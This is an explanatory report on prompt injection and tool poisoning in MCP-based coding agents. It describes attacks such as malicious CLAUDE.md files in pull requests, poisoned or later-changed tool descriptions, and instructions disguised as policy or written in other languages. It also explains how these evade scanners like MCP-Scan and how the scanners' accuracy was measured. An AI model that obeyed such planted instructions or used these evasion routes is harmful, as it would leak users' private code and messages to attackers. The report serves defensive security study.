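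These results don't rule out an attack like Levi's. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times, and they calculate that five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. They also tried ten rewordings of two attacks on one Claude model, and all of them failed, but an attacker can try many more.

They also found that attacks worked far better through a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read for the project owner's standing instructions. An outsider can include such a file in a pull request, and an agent that reviews the request automatically may load it as if the owner had written it. Seven of the nine models obeyed both attacks that used this route. In a separate test of defences, an agent that ignored everything from outside contributors resisted all nine pull-request attacks, but it then failed one of five legitimate review tasks. Lockdown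 mode involves the same trade-off.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows has a more flexible version of this filter, which ranks content by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has approved it. According to GitHub's documentation, public repositories get a fairly strict setting by default, but it is unclear whether this default was in force during Noma's test. The workflow's owner can also restrict the agent to named repositories, which would have stopped Noma's attack, but by default the agent can access every repository that the token can reach.

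Neither setting tracks where private data goes. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, acknowledges in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". The group plans to add a control based on secrecy labels that could prevent them. Each repository and agent has a set of tags. An agent may read from a repository only if the agent's tags include all of the repository's, and may write to one only if the repository's tags include all of the agent's.

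In the Pacman case, Claude would have needed the private repositories' tags to read them. The public game would not have had those tags, so Claude could not have opened the pull request, whatever instructions the issue contained. Unlike Invariant's rule, this system would let an agent read and compare several repositories in one session. But if applied strictly, it would also stop an agent with access to private code from making a harmless correction to the public game. When GitHub Next described the system, it was recording these tags but not yet using them to block anything.

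## What does MCP-Scan check, how reliable is such scanning, and what became of it at Snyk?

MCP-Scan is a free, open-source program that checks the tool descriptions of a user's MCP servers for hidden instructions and for changes since an earlier check. Invariant released it on 11 April 2025, ten days after its first notification. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven clients in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* and found that five had no static check of their own on what a server supplies.

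### What happens during a scan

The user starts a scan with a single command. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) explains that the program searches for the configuration files of clients such as Cursor, connects to the servers listed in them and fetches their tool descriptions. It runs some checks on the user's computer and sends the tool names and descriptions to Invariant's online service, whose models check them for malicious instructions. It also looks for descriptions that refer to another server's tools, as in the shadowing attack on email. It stores a hash of each tool so that a later scan can detect changes, a method Invariant calls tool pinning. A separate command prints the descriptions.

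Invariant kept data on tool descriptions and how they changed over time for its research, and advised anyone unwilling to share this data not to use the program. It did not collect the contents of tool calls. A later version, documented on PyPI's *mcp-scan* page, also gave each user's scans a persistent anonymous ID unless the user opted out. Descriptions from a company's internal servers could reveal what systems it runs, though those from public servers reveal little.

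MCP-Scan has to start a local server to get its descriptions, which means running the server's code. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that malicious code in the start-up routine will therefore run before the scan is complete. This adds little risk for a server that the user's client already starts every day. But someone who scans an unfamiliar server to decide whether to trust it has already let it run on their computer. It is safer to read the source code first or to scan inside an isolated container.

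Invariant later added a proxy mode, which inspects live traffic. The program temporarily changes the clients' configurations so that messages to and from the servers pass through a local gateway. Users can write rules that log or block calls and results, such as those that contain a password. They can also restrict the order of calls, as in the one-repository rule that Invariant proposed after the Pacman attack. Unlike a scan, the proxy runs entirely on the user's computer.

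The proxy can also deal with more of Invariant's own attacks. In the first Cursor experiment, the stolen key was in the arguments of a tool call, where a rule against secrets might have caught it. In the second WhatsApp experiment, the attacker's instructions arrived in a tool result, which a scan of descriptions does not cover.

### Tool pinning, step by step

The "fact of the day" server from the WhatsApp attack had a harmless description on its first launch and a poisoned one on its second. If a user adds this server to Cursor's configuration file and runs MCP-Scan before opening Cursor, the scan launches the server for the first time, receives the harmless description and stores its hash.

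When the user then opens Cursor, the server launches for the second time and supplies the poisoned text. MCP-Scan does not detect the change because it scans only when the user asks, as Invariant Labs' *MCP-Scan* documentation shows. If the next scan is on Friday and the server is still supplying the poisoned text, the hashes will differ and the program will report a change. By then, the agent could have been redirecting the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker for four days.

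The result is worse if the user opens Cursor first, approves the harmless description and then runs MCP-Scan. The scan then causes the second launch, so the first hash it stores is of the poisoned text. Later scans will find the text unchanged, and only the search for malicious instructions could catch it. An attacker could also try to give the scanner a harmless description and Cursor a poisoned one, since the two connect to the server separately.

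Invariant's documentation says that pinning can "detect and prevent" rug pulls, but an on-demand scan can only detect them, often too late. To prevent one, the client or a proxy would have to compare the tool description with its pinned version before the model received the text.

Pinning also misses attacks that leave the description alone, such as the changed code in postmark-mcp and the planted issue in the Pacman attack.

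Even without an attacker, a tool's description may not match its code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 servers with the underlying code, and judged that 9.93% did not match. Many of the mismatched tools did less than their descriptions said, while others had effects that their descriptions left out. One example in the paper is a weather tool whose code also stores the user's queries and reports them to an analytics service. A scanner that reads only the description would miss this, and the description's hash would never change.

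### How much does description scanning catch?

Shaikh and Montaruli, who measured how often models follow instructions in poisoned descriptions, also tested how well simple rules detect such descriptions. They used their own scanner (not MCP-Scan), which flagged descriptions that contained instruction-like phrases (such as a command followed by a tool name or web address), encoded text or more than 500 characters.

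The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers. Every detection came from the rule about instruction-like phrases. The length rule caught only scenarios that this rule also caught, and the rule about encoded text caught none, because the attackers' texts used a simple letter-substitution cipher that it did not cover.

Some of the 25 scenarios that the scanner missed had their instructions outside the description, for example in a tool result. Others presented them as a policy or wrote them in another language. The scanner's weakness with other languages is serious, because instructions in Chinese or German that were presented as a compliance requirement succeeded in 66.0% of runs in the main experiment. The scanner also missed instructions in invisible characters, but such Unicode tricks never worked on the models.

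Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as advising the model to use a different tool for reading text files. A false-alarm rate of 7.2% becomes a problem if poisoned descriptions are rare. If 1 description in 1,000 were poisoned, this scanner would flag about 4 poisoned descriptions and 720 harmless ones in every 10,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be real.

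Zhao and colleagues tested MCP-Scan on 120 malicious servers they had generated, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. It flagged only four. The total makes the program look worse than it is, because most of these attacks, such as malicious start-up code, are outside what it examines. But its result was weak even on poisoned tool descriptions, its speciality, where it caught four of the ten servers.

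Zhao and colleagues also tested AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that uses a language model to inspect the server's source code. It did much better overall but was no better at detecting poisoned tool descriptions, again catching four out of ten. It was also slow, taking about ten minutes per scan, and each scan cost about $0.50. Both scanners may have done poorly partly because this category included descriptions that merely exaggerate a tool's usefulness, which are harder to tell from ordinary advertising. The test dates from September 2025, and MCP-Scan's developers have changed the program a good deal since.

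False alarms are common in other scanners too. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 servers and found that existing scanners reported 96.89% of servers as risky. Fewer than half of the alerts they sampled and checked by hand were correct, and the scanners often contradicted one another. In a similar check of the scanner used for the registry census, Kraishan found that 56% of the sampled alerts were correct. The share ranged from 17% for command injection, where an attacker gets a server to run commands, to 93% for software dependencies without a fixed version.

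### How many servers are poisoned?

Three studies reported very different rates of tool poisoning. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, reported it in 5.5% of servers, from a collection of 1,899. Kraishan found none among 14,353. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reported it in 47 of 414, or 11.4%.

Hasan and colleagues got the 5.5% figure by using MCP-Scan to look for MCP-specific flaws in 343 servers from MCP's official collection and 1,556 from elsewhere on GitHub. The figure therefore depends on the accuracy of an early version of a scanner that later did poorly in Zhao and colleagues' test. Huang and colleagues repeat the figure without mentioning the scanner, which makes it sound more like a count of confirmed cases.

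The headline figure also doesn't show how many of the 1,899 servers MCP-Scan could examine. It may have been far fewer, because the program needs a running server. Chen and colleagues used AI agents to repair servers that would not start, but could still run live tests on only about 37,000 of their 64,611. A sample from GitHub may also include servers written to demonstrate the attack, such as the one in MCP-Scan's own repository.

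Kraishan's result of zero covers only overt poisoning. The scanner searched tool descriptions in the servers' source code for patterns typical of published attacks, such as instructions to hide something from the user or to read credential files first. It found no matches, and Kraishan calculated from this that at most 0.027% of servers contain such poisoning, at 95% confidence. However, the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. With 4,238 as the sample size, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.09%, which is still very low.

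The larger uncertainty is what the patterns miss. Kraishan acknowledges that they cannot detect disguised instructions, and Shaikh and Montaruli found that rules of a similar kind missed more than half of their attack scenarios. A remote server can also send descriptions that differ from its published code. The census did not test for this because it never connected to any server.

Padilla did connect to servers, all of them on the public internet, in July 2026. Of the servers found in one search, 41.6% were gone three days later. Padilla's "tool poisoning" category is much broader than Invariant's. It includes known injection phrases in descriptions, but also tool definitions that change without notice between two requests, which can happen for harmless reasons.

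Another of Padilla's tests checks whether an outsider can plant a fake tool. The testing program puts a tool definition inside an ordinary call and looks for it in the server's later responses, so a server that merely repeats its input could fail. Padilla does not say how many of the 47 servers failed each test or how many of the failures were false alarms, and asks readers to treat such counts as estimates. The three vulnerabilities Padilla describes in detail are all failures to check input properly, not poisoned tool descriptions.

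A fourth count is closer to Kraishan's. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports 18 servers with suspicious tool information across four registries, or about 0.06% of the entries analysed. Even so, the 18 include five whose developers had apparently just mentioned other tools in their descriptions without realising that this could confuse a model. One example is an email tool whose description recommended another tool for marking messages as handled.

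Crude poisoning of the kind Invariant demonstrated is therefore probably rare in published servers, and the two high figures are poor evidence against this. The prevalence of disguised poisoning is unknown, because the scanners available to count it miss it in tests.

### From MCP-Scan to Agent Scan

Snyk, which sells software for finding security flaws in code, bought Invariant on 24 June 2025, twelve weeks after the first notification. The price was undisclosed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). Snyk's chief executive, Peter McKay, said customers would now have one platform for vulnerabilities in both ordinary applications and AI agents. Snyk also wanted Invariant's researchers for its new research arm, Snyk Labs. The purchase included Invariant's other products, among them Guardrails and Explorer, a dashboard for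 watching what agents do.

Snyk has since renamed the scanner Agent Scan. From version 0.4 it can also check agent skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of task, but it does so only if the user asks. Skills pose much the same problem as tool descriptions, because an attacker can hide instructions in text that a model is meant to follow. The scanner also looks for passwords and keys that developers have left in skills.

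Users now need a Snyk account and an access token, and the program sends their skills to Snyk along with tool names and descriptions. The manual for version 0.4.16 no longer lists the proxy mode and doesn't mention tool pinning or rug pulls. Snyk offers companies a background mode that scans employees' computers at regular intervals and reports to a central service. This would shorten the wait in the WhatsApp example, but it only reports problems and does not run between the agent and its tools as the proxy did.

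Snyk treats large-scale scanning through the standard service as abuse and blocks the accounts of people who do it. Anyone repeating Hasan and colleagues' count with the current scanner would first have to make an arrangement with Snyk, which makes it harder for outsiders to measure how well the scanner works.

The project is still active. In late August 2026, the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms listed version 0.6.0, 426 code changes in the past year and nearly 3,000 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks. Fischer, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner were among the four largest contributors over the project's lifetime. The program that runs on the user's computer is still open source, but Snyk runs part of the analysis on its own servers and does not accept code from outsiders.

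### Does the commercial interest matter?

Invariant's posts recommended its own products. The launch post for MCP-Scan, for instance, invited readers worried about MCP to sign up for Guardrails. Scans also gave the company a growing collection of tool descriptions to study.

Wang and colleagues and Shaikh and Montaruli both got models to follow poisoned descriptions in their own tests, so the evidence for the attacks does not come from Invariant alone. Invariant also published enough detail for others to check its demonstrations. Its descriptions of the danger and the remedy warrant more caution, because the headline about GitHub's server overstated the danger and the claim that MCP-Scan prevents rug pulls overstated the protection it offers.

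Invariant's launch post and documentation also give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for MCP-Scan, so a user could not tell how far to trust a clean result. Shaikh and Montaruli have commercial ties too, since they work for Dynatrace, which sells software monitoring, but they published their scanner's misses and false alarms along with its successes.
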